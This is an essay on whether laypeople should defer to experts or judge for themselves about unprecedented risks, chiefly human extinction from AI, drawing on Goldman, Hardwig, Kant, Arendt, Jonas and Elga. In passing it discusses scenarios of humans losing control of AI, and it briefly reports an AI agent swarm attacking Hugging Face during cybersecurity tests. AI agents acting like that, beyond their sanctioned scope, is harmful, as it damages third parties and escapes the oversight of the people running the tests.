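# Expert authority and individual moral judgement on unprecedented technological risks

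## What it means to defer to experts, and why a new kind of risk makes it hard

Expert authority is the weight people give to someone's judgement because that person knows more about the matter than they do. Most people rely on it daily, in medicine, engineering and law. It is harder to rely on when a risk is unprecedented, because there are no past cases to show how often the danger occurs or whose predictions about it come true. Physicists faced such a risk when they built the first atomic bomb, as did biologists when they first spliced genes between species. Today the most disputed example is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Some people conclude that nobody knows enough about such a danger to deserve trust, so each person must make their own moral judgement. Others would defer to the best experts available, even if their knowledge is weak, or would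 have the public decide together.

Josh Marshall, founder and editor of the American political news site Talking Points Memo, ran into this difficulty in the autumn of 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic, a leading AI company, had set off weeks of argument about AI and human extinction. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Marshall complained that the industry calls AI essential and inevitable while also saying it may well kill everyone within a few years. He also noticed that the people building AI and the people warning about it often belong to the same overlapping movements: effective altruism, which tries to do the most good by analysis rather than sentiment; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future; and a subculture whose members call themselves rationalists.

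A friend replied that the risks could be real even if the people warning of them were strange, and recommended a recent report from RAND, a think tank with long ties to the US government and military. Marshall read it and wrote about it in *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, an 8 October post on Talking Points Memo. The report's footnotes overwhelmingly cited the same circle: the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the institutes that formed around them. Marshall saw a "garbage-in, garbage-out problem" and, underlying it, "a lack of reliable narrators". Marshall would not take these authors' word for anything, but could not name anyone better.

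The criticism of RAND is partly fair, because a reader who distrusts Bostrom and Yudkowsky doesn't get an independent second opinion from RAND if it took its premises from them. But the footnotes show only that RAND relied on them, not that it was wrong, and almost any report on extinction by AI would cite them because for many years few people outside their circle wrote about it at length. Marshall also liked RAND's recommendations, which were to make sure that new systems are safe before anyone builds or releases them, and to open the decisions to publicly accountable institutions. Marshall thought these obvious from the way governments already treat munitions and nuclear power, so they can be sound even if RAND's sources are unreliable. In the earlier Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, Marshall called the advocates' ideas absurd but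 added that nobody can go from there to "AI is fine". Discrediting the advocates removes a reason to believe their warnings, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

### Experts, novices and deference

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert in a domain as someone who has many true beliefs about it and the skill to apply them to new questions. An expert must do better than most people, but that is not enough. If nearly everyone has many false beliefs about a subject and Jones avoids a few of them, Jones still knows too few truths to be an expert. Goldman admits that the threshold for expertise is vague.

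This is expertise in the objective sense, which a person has or lacks whatever anyone thinks. A reputational expert is someone whom many people believe to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. For example, Marshall's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, in Talking Points Memo, recommends Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, as "highly respected and knowledgable". The recommendation covers both his reputation and his actual knowledge, but a newcomer to the subject can readily check only his reputation.

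Goldman also distinguishes a field's primary questions, the ones its researchers most want to answer, from its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent researchers make of them. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both. Someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is still an expert in a weak sense, even if their answers to the primary ones are largely wrong. For example, someone could know every published argument about extinction by AI and still be mistaken about whether it will happen. Since nobody can yet check an answer to that primary question, weak expertise is the only kind anyone can openly demonstrate on it.

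A novice lacks the knowledge to assess claims in a domain directly. Marshall, who writes about American politics from long study, is a self-declared novice on AI and lacks "the qualifications or foundational knowledge" to settle questions about it. A novice can defer, which means adopting another person's judgement because it is that person's, without relying on one's own assessment of the reasons. A novice can also form an independent judgement by weighing the arguments and evidence. Most people mix the two. A patient may read up on an illness and question the doctor closely, then take the doctor's word for the dose.

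Deference works well on an aeroplane. Passengers cannot read the weather radar, so they are sensible to let the captain decide whether to divert around a storm. The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on an expert "blind", because the layperson does not have the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a novice can still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. Passengers have many such reasons, since regulators test pilots before licensing them, investigators study crashes and publish their findings, and the captain shares the risk of a crash.

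Such reasons can also disappear when the listener learns more about the speaker. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while a voice nearby describes the passing traffic. It is reasonable to believe the voice until the listener looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to compare rival experts, including their track records, or how well their past predictions matched what happened. The problem of recognizing experts goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether one person can tell a real doctor from a fake one.

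### What is missing when a risk has no precedent

The passengers' confidence depends on things that are absent in the case of extinction by AI, including a record of past cases. Investigators can count crashes per million flights and compare airlines, aircraft and decades. No such count can exist for human extinction by AI, because nobody would survive the first case to record it.

Experts on AI risk also lack repeated trials. An engineer can load a model bridge until it breaks, then build another and change one beam. AI developers can learn a great deal about how their systems behave by testing them. But a test of today's system, where failure does little harm, can't directly show how a more capable system will behave where failure cannot be undone. Forecasters have to infer that from the tests, and much of their disagreement is about the inference.

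Without trials, there is little feedback on experts' forecasts. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), estimated a chance of more than 10% that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. Suppose his figure was exactly 10% and a rival forecaster's was 1%. The first forecast then gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving the decade, and the rival's gives it 99%. If humanity does survive, someone who began evenly divided between the two forecasters should favour the rival by only about 52 to 48. That person would have learned almost nothing in ten years about whom to trust, and if extinction came, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

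Suppose that two surgeons disagree in the same way about an operation, one expecting 10% of patients to die and the other 1%. If one patient dies in the first 100 operations, the evidence favours the lower figure by more than 1,200 to one. A hospital can find out within months which surgeon to believe. The surgeons may be no cleverer than the AI forecasters, but they can use the results of operations to correct their estimates.

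Finally, there is no agreed discipline whose members count as the experts on extinction by AI. Medicine has medical schools and licensing boards. Goldman observes that such credentials ultimately rest on agreement among established authorities about a field's basic methods and facts, and no such agreement exists for extinction by AI. A computer scientist knows how the systems work, an economist knows how competing firms behave, and a military strategist knows how states respond to threats, but none of them is obviously an expert on the whole question. The people cited in RAND's footnotes are mostly philosophers. Their critics can fairly ask why philosophy should be the relevant discipline, but would have trouble saying which one should be.

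How much of AI risk is unprecedented in this sense is debatable. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing risks rather than simply adding a new category. To the extent that this is right, experts with track records are available. People who have fought epidemics know something about engineered ones, and people who defend computer networks know something about automated attacks. This applies less to the scenario that most alarms Hubinger and Coxon, in which people lose control of the AI systems themselves.

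Daniel Carpenter (2026) makes a different objection in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. The US government has for years required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would help with planning, since an analyst can work out what a given disaster would destroy without having seen one. But a decision-maker also needs to know how likely the disaster is, which is still hard to estimate without past cases.

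### The argument in steps

The case against relying on experts about such a risk runs as follows:

1. Nobody is a trustworthy expert on the risk.
2. A person has good reason to defer only to trustworthy experts whom that person can identify.
3. So nobody has good reason to defer to anyone about this risk.
4. So each person must make their own moral judgement about it.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, so anyone who rejects it must deny one of them. They could find experts who have earned some trust, or argue that it can be sensible to defer to a weak expert when one's own opinion is weaker still. Step 2 also means that the argument does not strictly need step 1, because real experts are no help to novices who cannot tell them from pretenders.

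Step 4 does not follow from step 3, and the trouble lies in two places.

Step 4 is about moral judgement, while the steps before it are about knowledge of facts. How likely a harm is, and how many people it would kill, are factual questions even when nobody can answer them. What may be risked, by whom and with whose consent are moral questions. In medicine, the surgeon estimates the chance of dying during an operation, and the patient decides whether the operation is worth that risk. Similarly, suppose that a company may go ahead with a new AI system only if the probability of catastrophe, *p*, is below some limit, *t*. Experts on AI might one day be able to estimate *p*, but testing cannot determine *t*, which depends on what the benefits are worth, who receives them, and whether the people in danger agreed to the risk. A single limit is too crude in any case, since a climber may freely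 accept a risk that nobody may impose on a stranger.

People can therefore agree on the odds and disagree completely about what to do. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) objects to the values of utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce. According to Hendrycks, they imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Someone with that hope could accept a far higher *t* than Hendrycks would, even with the same *p*. The two questions are also connected, because people can't define *p* until they decide whether it would be a catastrophe or a success if happy machines replaced humanity, which is itself a moral question.

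Marshall mixes the two kinds of question when he faults the advocates, in a Talking Points Memo post of 8 October, for both ethically dubious values and sloppy thinking. Sloppy thinking is a reason to doubt their estimate of the danger. Dubious values could also give them a motive to distort that estimate, but are more directly a reason to keep them from deciding how much danger is acceptable.

Separating the questions shows that step 4 might be true even if step 1 were false. Even if a forecaster with a perfect record put the chance of extinction at 10%, everyone would still have to ask whether 10% is tolerable. But people who reject the experts' estimates and judge for themselves still need some estimate in order to act, and showing that the experts are unreliable does not show that an amateur's guess is better.

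The words "each person" are also a problem, because nothing in steps 1 to 3 concerns how many people should make the decision. If no expert can make it for them, people might decide separately, each by their own conscience, or together through legislatures, courts and regulators. Individual conscience can settle whether someone takes a job at an AI company, but not whether the company trains its next system, because that exposes everybody to the consequences.

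### Who holds which view

Marshall argues for a collective response. *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse*, in Talking Points Memo, compares the present state of AI to a Manhattan Project in which the government left the atomic bomb to a few private companies, offered a trillion dollars to whichever finished first, and agreed not to look at their safety precautions. The post treats talk of extinction as a distraction but still calls for oversight, so on this view the public can act without first finding out who is right about the worst case. Cornelia Walther (2026), in *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone*, takes the threat to humanity seriously and also refuses to leave its prevention to a handful of companies. Marshall reports that a significant number of senior people in the industry apparently agree, saying in private that they are making decisions that belong to the public.

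Defenders of deference tend to hold some form of epistemic modesty, the view that one should give one's own opinion no more weight than its reliability justifies compared with other people's. They need to believe only that the experts are better placed to judge than the person asking, not that the experts judge well. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley require even less for trust, holding that a speaker's bare assertion gives a hearer some reason to believe it, even if the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. This does not help when two speakers contradict each other, as Goldman points out, and experts contradict each other about extinction by AI.

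The essay *red teaming existential risk from ai* defends the view that people should judge for themselves. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site of the movement that Marshall distrusts, and asks whether people accept experts' forecasts of doom too willingly. It argues that experts have the same cognitive biases as everyone else, so the number who hold a belief is a poor substitute for evidence, and that people should dismiss long-range forecasts that come with low confidence. Two journalists have also reached their own verdicts. Franzen, who reports Hubinger's estimate, worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story and that it is time to challenge it.

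## The case for judging the matter yourself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell people to judge the danger of AI for themselves. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk, and Soares is its president. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. A page on the book's website, *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, names eminent researchers on both sides. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped pioneer modern AI, puts the odds that AI kills everyone above 50%. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, also leading figures in the field, hold the opposite view. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to read and assess the arguments, and to treat any explanation of why the experts disagree as an afterthought. They do not ask readers to work out which side is better qualified.

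They think outsiders can do this because the main conclusion does not depend on the details. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they regard it as an "easy call" that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, even if it is hard to foresee what the technology will do along the way. Similarly, someone who has never played chess can predict that a champion will beat a beginner without predicting any of the moves. But that person knows that champions have beaten beginners many times. Nobody has yet seen people try to control a machine that is better than them at everything, so this prediction rests on argument alone.

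### Why disagreement may be a bad sign

Many people are reassured when experts disagree about a danger, and for most technologies this is reasonable. Experts who disagree about how something works do not yet understand it, and people can rarely build a powerful version of something they do not understand. When physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near making an atomic bomb, because building one requires detailed knowledge of what happens inside it. An observer who knew no physics could have inferred from their arguments that no atomic bomb was about to destroy a city.

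Yudkowsky and Soares think this inference fails for AI because companies "grow" their systems. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but they do not design the mechanism that results. They can therefore make a system more capable without learning how it works. If Anyone Builds It describes imaginary physicists who grow nuclear bombs in this way, making larger and larger explosions. Two-thirds of the most decorated scientists warn that the devices may kill distant civilians with radiation, and the rest reply that somebody is always predicting doom. Nobody would take comfort from that disagreement. The three researchers who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work behind modern AI are split in the same proportions, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warning of the danger and LeCun dismissing it.

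This argument removes a reason for calm but, as Yudkowsky and Soares accept, does not show that AI is dangerous. Researchers would also disagree about a harmless technology that was poorly understood. The comparison with nuclear weapons is uneven too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe, but that agreement concerns what happens when people use finished weapons on each other. AI researchers disagree about whether a machine that nobody has built would escape control, which experts might dispute even in a mature field.

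People have also built other technologies before they understood the theory behind them. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics. Boilers burst and killed people, but the survivors could examine the wreckage and build stronger ones. Poor understanding is much more dangerous when the first serious failure may leave nobody to learn from it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right to worry, this danger matters more than the disagreement between experts.

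### Thinking for oneself when the rules fail

The demand that people use their own judgement is much older than AI. In his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. He calls it self-incurred when people have enough understanding but lack the courage to use it. He argues that dependence is comfortable, because someone who can pay for a book, a pastor and a doctor need not think about science, conscience or diet. He adds that the guardians who do the thinking exaggerate the danger of managing without them. He compares their dependants to small children in a walking frame, who would learn to walk after a few falls if allowed to try.

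Kant still expects people to follow instructions. An army officer must carry out orders, a citizen must pay taxes, and a clergyman must teach his church's doctrine to the congregation. But each of them must also be free to publish criticisms of the orders, the taxes or the doctrine. Kant objects most strongly to any agreement that permanently bars people from questioning a doctrine, because one generation has no right to stop the next from correcting its mistakes. His test is whether a people could impose such a rule on itself, and he thinks it could do so only for a short time, in the expectation of something better. On this test, people could let a body of experts set safety rules for AI, as long as the rules were provisional and anyone could publish criticisms of them.

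Kant's argument has less force against deference on technical questions. He blames people who could think for themselves but don't dare to, whereas a novice who cannot follow a paper on machine learning lacks knowledge that courage can't supply. A child learning to walk also notices a fall at once, but someone with a mistaken view of extinction by AI may never discover the mistake.

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, asked what people can do when the moral rules they grew up with fail. In her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, she calls an event unprecedented if the general rules do not foresee it even as an exception. This lack of a rule is a moral counterpart to the lack of past cases for a new technology. Under Hitler the law commanded the murder of innocent people, so anyone who relied on the law and respectable opinion would do wrong.

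Arendt wanted to know why a few people refused to take part. She thought they had asked themselves whether they could go on living with themselves after doing what the regime wanted. They needed no special intelligence or education to ask this, only the habit of examining their own conduct. She did not think that they had better values or held the old ones more firmly. In her experience, the respectable members of society were the first to yield, exchanging one set of rules for another. She therefore thought doubters more reliable in such times than people who hold fast to accepted standards.

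Arendt also attacks the excuses of those who did take part. Some said they stayed in their jobs to prevent something worse. She replies that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil, and that officials had accepted one anti-Jewish measure after another for this reason. Others said they only obeyed. She would ask them "Why did you support?", because a leader is helpless without the people who carry out the orders. Critics of AI companies have begun to use similar language. The NonZero Newsletter (2026) lists a segment on whether AI builders are "just following orders" in a July conversation between the writer Robert Wright and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development.

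Comparing AI engineers to the officials who organised deportations goes too far if it treats the two cases as alike. The officials were taking part in a crime already under way, whereas many AI engineers sincerely expect their work to do good and disagree with their critics about what will happen. Arendt's argument is about moral judgement, and it gives no reason to think that doubters are better at forecasting. Her account of who refused is her own interpretation, and she gives no count to support it. Her argument does help answer the objection "Who am I to judge?", which she considered a false modesty that lets people avoid blaming anyone, including themselves.

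### Acting when nobody can foresee the results

The people Arendt admired could see what they were refusing to do, but Hans Jonas, another philosopher who had left Germany in the 1930s, was concerned with actions whose results nobody can foresee. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) observes that older systems of ethics dealt with how people treat others who are alive and close by, which required only the kind of knowledge that anyone of good will can have. He quotes Kant's claim that nobody needs science or philosophy to know how to be honest and good.

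Jonas thinks that modern technology has made such knowledge insufficient. Its effects now reach across the planet and far into the future, and they accumulate until nobody can reverse them. Each change also alters the conditions in which people make the next one, so they keep facing situations for which experience has not prepared them. Jonas concludes that people have a duty to know what their technology will do. They can't fully meet this duty because their ability to predict lags behind their ability to act, so he treats ignorance of the consequences as a reason for restraint. If nobody has shown a new product to be dangerous because nobody can tell what it will do, that is, on Jonas's view, an argument against going ahead with it.

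Jonas turned this into a rule for weighing forecasts in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984). Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’* that the rule favours the prophecy of doom over the prophecy of hope when a technology might damage the environment or alter human biology. Scholars generally regard the book as the foundation of the precautionary principle, the policy of guarding against a serious harm before anyone has proved it will occur.

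Jonas's rule is attractive because people can follow it without knowing how likely the disaster is. If they heed a false warning, they lose the technology's benefits, perhaps only for a while, but they can never correct the mistake of ignoring a true warning of extinction. Jonas held that humanity ought to continue however much happiness or unhappiness the future contains, and he did not think of the choice as a trade between harms and benefits.

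But the rule gives no answer when there is a prophecy of doom on both sides. Suppose one scientist predicts that advanced AI will kill everyone, and another predicts that a pandemic will kill everyone unless advanced AI helps to stop it. People would have to estimate which prediction is more plausible, which the rule was meant to spare them from doing.

Jonas's work is also awkward to cite in support of each person deciding alone. He addressed his imperative to public policy because he thought private conduct was too small in scale for it to apply. He doubted that elected governments could follow it either, since people not yet born have no votes and no lobby. In the book, he even raises the possibility of a well-meaning tyranny and of a "noble lie", a deception for the public good. Dinneen reads these passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing willingly before circumstances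 force them to. Marianna Gensabella Furnari, a critic Dinneen discusses, calls the noble lie self-contradictory because it would use coercion to impose a responsibility that should come from freedom. Even on Dinneen's more charitable reading, Jonas supports caution by society as a whole much more than private judgement.

### How institutions and neighbours can be wrong

Someone who disagrees with established institutions should be able to explain how those institutions missed what one person noticed. Yudkowsky offers an explanation in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), starting with the stock market. An amateur who thinks a well-known share is far too cheap is probably wrong, because professionals who noticed the same thing could make money by buying it, and their buying would raise the price. Pricing mistakes tend to disappear because somebody profits from correcting them. Where nobody profits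 from correcting a mistake, Yudkowsky argues, it can last for years even if many people can see it.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought much too tight. The officials who set it would not have grown rich by getting it right, and economists who saw the mistake could not make money by correcting it. He believed he could recognise the error without being an economist. But he had learned of it from economists who criticised the bank, so he was still relying on experts and choosing which of them to believe.

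He therefore judges an institution's incentives by whether the people in charge would gain by making the right decision, whether those who know better can get the information to them, and whether anyone could improve matters by acting alone. AI companies do badly on this test. A company that delays a risky system loses customers and investors immediately, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If it stops alone, a rival may go ahead. But critics of AI have incentives too, since an alarming book can sell well even if it is wrong. The test can show where a mistake might go uncorrected, but not whether anyone has made one, or whether they have exaggerated or underestimated the danger.

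Ordinary people's calm can mislead in a similar way. Someone who hears an alarming claim often looks around, sees that nobody else seems worried, and decides that things are probably fine. The people around them may have become calm in the same way. If 100 people on a train are calm, but 99 of them are calm only because the others are, their calm reflects one person's assessment of the evidence. In early March 2020, COVID-19 cases were doubling every few days and the figures were in the news, yet people in London kept discussing their plans for the spring.

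People worried about AI saw the same pattern in the summer of 2026. A swarm of AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that alarm spread within hours of the publication of their 91-page report. Anyone could read the report, but people who looked to their neighbours for guidance would have seen them going to work as usual. Some may have been hiding their concern. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that people have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist.

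Alarm can spread by imitation as well. Someone whose friends all work on AI safety meets worried people every day, but if 100 colleagues have frightened one another, their worry does not represent 100 separate assessments. Calm neighbours might also have read the evidence and found it unconvincing, or concluded that they could do nothing about the danger. Other people's alarm or calm is a poor guide to the danger, so anyone who wants to know about it has to look at the evidence.

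People who have examined the matter themselves still have to decide whether to act. In an August 2026 post, *You can't have courage for someone else*, Elmore argued that people can inspire courage in others but never have it for them. Elmore had written in June that even the most accurate map is worth nothing without soldiers who will do something with it. Elmore thus extends Kant's point from thought to action. An expert can give someone a probability, but only that person can find the resolve to leave a well-paid job or speak up at a meeting.

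In another post from June, Elmore wrote that effective altruists and rationalists use "good epistemics", meaning sound habits of reasoning, as a code for having the right background and sharing their assumptions. If so, newcomers who defer to people with a reputation for good reasoning may only be deferring to a social circle. But a brave person can still be wrong, and can then do more damage than a timid one, especially where one person acting alone can harm everybody.

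### Whether this licenses every crank

A campaigner who believes that vaccines cause autism could make almost all of these arguments. The campaigner is brave, has read the evidence personally, thinks doctors disagree because of drug companies' incentives, and believes the calm majority has failed to notice the danger. If such reasons entitle people to trust their own judgement about AI, they seem to entitle the campaigner to do the same about vaccines.

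People who predict disaster have an especially poor record. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Thomas Malthus's prediction of a population catastrophe and the Y2K bug, which was supposed to bring down the world's computers on 1 January 2000. Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari answers that an overconfident, inconsistent, serial doom-monger can still be right. That is true of every doom-monger, so it gives no reason to believe Yudkowsky.

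Jonas defended false alarms in another way. In a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he writes that people prophesy doom to prevent it, so it would be unjust to mock them when things turn out less badly. This is a fair defence of the Y2K warnings, since programmers spent years repairing software beforehand. It does not work for Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology, because by 2010 nobody had built the machines he feared. Anyone who uses Jonas's defence should be able to name what people did in response to the warning and explain how it could have prevented the harm.

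Yudkowsky and Soares answer more simply that readers can see when a crank's arguments are bad. They write that the quality of the arguments about AI "mostly speaks for itself". The reviews of their book are a small test of this. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts their terms and treats the truth of the book's claim as the only question that matters. Kraus (2025) weighed the case and reached the conclusion in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the book vague and its argument "completely abstract", although the reviewer had been excited about it and expected a clear account of how modern AI systems work and why they are dangerous. Even willing readers do not all find the arguments compelling, so outsiders cannot count on the better case being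 obvious.

A reader who judges arguments fairly well would still accept many false alarms. Suppose that 1% of warnings of global catastrophe are true, and that the reader correctly judges 80% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. Of 10,000 warnings, the reader would accept 80 of the 100 true ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 false ones, so fewer than 4% of the accepted warnings would be true. A 4% chance of catastrophe is a good reason to investigate further and take precautions, but it is far from the certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

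In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky tells people who trust their own judgement to run experiments, place bets and admit their mistakes. This is sound advice for telling insight from crankery on questions that events will soon settle, but it is much less useful on extinction, because someone who bet that humanity would die out could never collect.

The objection is much weaker if people claim the right to judge for themselves only where nobody has a record of success. Researchers have tested vaccines in large trials, and doctors have used them to eradicate smallpox. Anti-vaccine campaigners therefore have good reason to defer, as does anyone who rejects well-tested medicine or physics. Nobody has a comparable record on extinction by AI. This limit excludes most cranks, but not those who invent a wholly new danger. Answering them requires finding the flaw in their argument, which may take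 knowledge a novice lacks.

### Using experts without deferring to them

People who judge for themselves can still learn a great deal from experts. Before telling readers to assess the arguments, Yudkowsky and Soares mention Hinton's estimate and the more than 300 AI scientists who signed a public statement about the risk in 2023. They cite these to show that the arguments are worth considering, and leave readers to decide whether to accept them. A reader could ask why Hinton is worried and LeCun is not, find the claim on which they disagree, and consult a specialist about the evidence for it. On this view, readers should not adopt Hinton's estimate because it is his, or settle the question just by counting the famous names on each side.

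In practice nobody can judge such a question without taking some facts on trust. A reader who believes that AI companies do not understand their own systems has probably never examined one and got the claim from Yudkowsky and Soares or another specialist. A novice can accept many such premises from experts and still work out independently whether the conclusion follows. It helps to check which premises opposing experts share, because a novice can rely more confidently on a premise that Hinton and LeCun both accept than on one that only Hinton accepts.

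## The case for deferring to experts even when they are weak

A novice who takes premises from experts still has to draw the right conclusion from them, and an expert may be better at that too. Defenders of deference therefore reject the second step of the argument against relying on experts, that people have good reason to defer only to trustworthy ones. They think an expert only needs to be more reliable than the person asking, just as walkers lost in fog should follow a companion with a poor sense of direction if their own is worse.

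John Hardwig begins *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) by observing that people have little evidence for most of what they believe. He believes that relativity physics is correct, although he struggled with first-year calculus and cannot read the papers that support it. But he has good reasons to think that physicists have good reasons for believing it, and he argues that this is enough to make his own belief rational. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known.

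Experts also rely on other experts within their own fields. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Anyone who tried to repeat the work alone would have finished long after the result was obsolete.

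Hardwig calls Kant's maxim of thinking for oneself a "romantic ideal". People who followed it on every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who deferred to experts. He holds that a patient whose doctors disagree should not make their own diagnosis, even after reading up on the illness. Yudkowsky and Soares give nearly the opposite advice about AI, which is to read the arguments and assess them. A layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can judge its merit. The layperson may therefore have to accept that the objection fails while still finding it convincing.

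Hardwig writes that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. But he assumes that long inquiry helps to answer the question. Forecasters get almost no feedback on extinction by AI, so 20 years of thinking about it may not make anyone a better judge, and Hardwig's argument cannot show whether it does.

Hardwig allows other exceptions. Laypeople cannot defer to experts they have no way to identify, and they may refuse to defer to someone they have reason to think biased or dishonest. He thinks an expert's bias matters more to laypeople than to the expert's colleagues, who can test the arguments themselves. On this view, Marshall was entitled to hold the AI industry's interests against its spokespeople. When the best experts disagree, Hardwig thinks laypeople should suspend belief. Most people would then have no opinion about extinction by AI, yet they would still have to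 decide how to vote and where to work.

### How much better the expert has to be

Suppose a novice answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an expert 70%, that they make their mistakes independently, and that yes and no are equally likely before anyone looks into a question. Only the expert is right on 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of questions, and only the novice is right on 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. They therefore disagree on 46% of questions, and the expert is right in 0.28/0.46, or about 61%, of those disagreements.

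This expert is weak, with three wrong answers in every ten. But a novice who always adopts the expert's answer will get 70 questions right out of 100 instead of 60. The advantage disappears if the expert is no better than the novice, and becomes a disadvantage if the expert is worse:

| Expert's reliability | Expert right, novice wrong | Novice right, expert wrong | Chance that the expert is right when they disagree |
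| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 36% | 6% | 86% |
| 70% | 28% | 18% | 61% |
| 60% | 24% | 24% | 50% |
| 55% | 22% | 27% | 45% |

The assumption of independence affects these figures but not which person to believe. If the novice and the expert had learned from the same books, they would disagree less often. But in every 100 questions, the expert would still be right in ten more disagreements than the novice, because the expert answers 70 correctly and the novice 60.

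Whether a novice should defer thus depends on how the expert's reliability on the question at hand compares with their own, and the expert's reliability is the harder of the two to estimate. An AI researcher might be right 70% of the time about whether a training method will work, but do no better than a coin toss on how governments will respond to an emergency. A forecast of extinction may depend on both. A novice who thinks the researcher's reliability on the whole question is equally likely to be 70% or 50% should treat it as 60%, and would gain nothing by deferring if their own reliability is already 60%.

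The novice's own 60% is just as uncertain. People who point out that nobody has a track record on extinction by AI rarely acknowledge that this includes them. If neither the novice nor the experts can do better than chance, their disagreement gives no reason to favour either side. To justify keeping their own answer, the novice needs a reason to think they are better at this question than the experts.

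The example also assumes that both answers start out equally likely. A very improbable claim remains improbable even after a fairly reliable person endorses it, for the same reason that a fairly good judge of warnings accepts many false alarms. Two people can therefore agree on how reliable Hinton is but react very differently to his warning, because one of them already thought extinction by AI far less likely.

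### The expert rule and its exceptions

Experts on AI often give a probability instead of a yes or a no. Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, sets out what it would mean to defer to such an expert completely:

P(H | the expert's credence in H is x) = x

Here P is the listener's probability, H is any claim in the expert's field, the vertical bar means "given that", and a credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. If a weather forecaster is 60% confident that it will rain, a listener who follows this rule and learns her forecast also becomes 60% confident.

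The rule fails if the expert is not thinking properly. Elga's example is a forecaster who has plenty of data but is plainly drunk. It also fails if the listener knows something that the expert does not. Suppose that the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener should then adopt the credence that the forecaster would have if she knew about the seeding. In symbols, if P′ stands for the expert's credences and X for the listener's extra information, the rule becomes

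P(H | the expert's credences are P′) = P′(H | X)

Elga calls an adviser treated this way a guru. An employee of an AI company who had seen an unpublished test result could use this version of the rule. Copying the forecast of an outside expert who had not seen the result would be a mistake, but the employee could ask how the result would change that forecast.

Even the revised rule fails if the expert's opinion is absurd. Someone whose forecaster confidently predicted a rain of eggplants would conclude that the forecaster had gone mad. Elga adds that people can't be certain of their own ability to pick good advisers, so even a perfect adviser does not deserve absolute trust. He concludes that complete deference is reasonable only in highly idealised circumstances.

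Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, show that rules of Elga's first kind become inconsistent when an expert is less than certain that she deserves deference. For example, suppose an expert is only 90% sure what her own credences are. A listener who learns exactly what they are is 100% sure of them, but under the rule should be only 90% sure, as the expert is. Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert should instead mean preferring to base one's decisions on the expert's opinions over one's own. This definition suits forecasts about AI better, since any sensible forecaster will have doubts about their own forecast.

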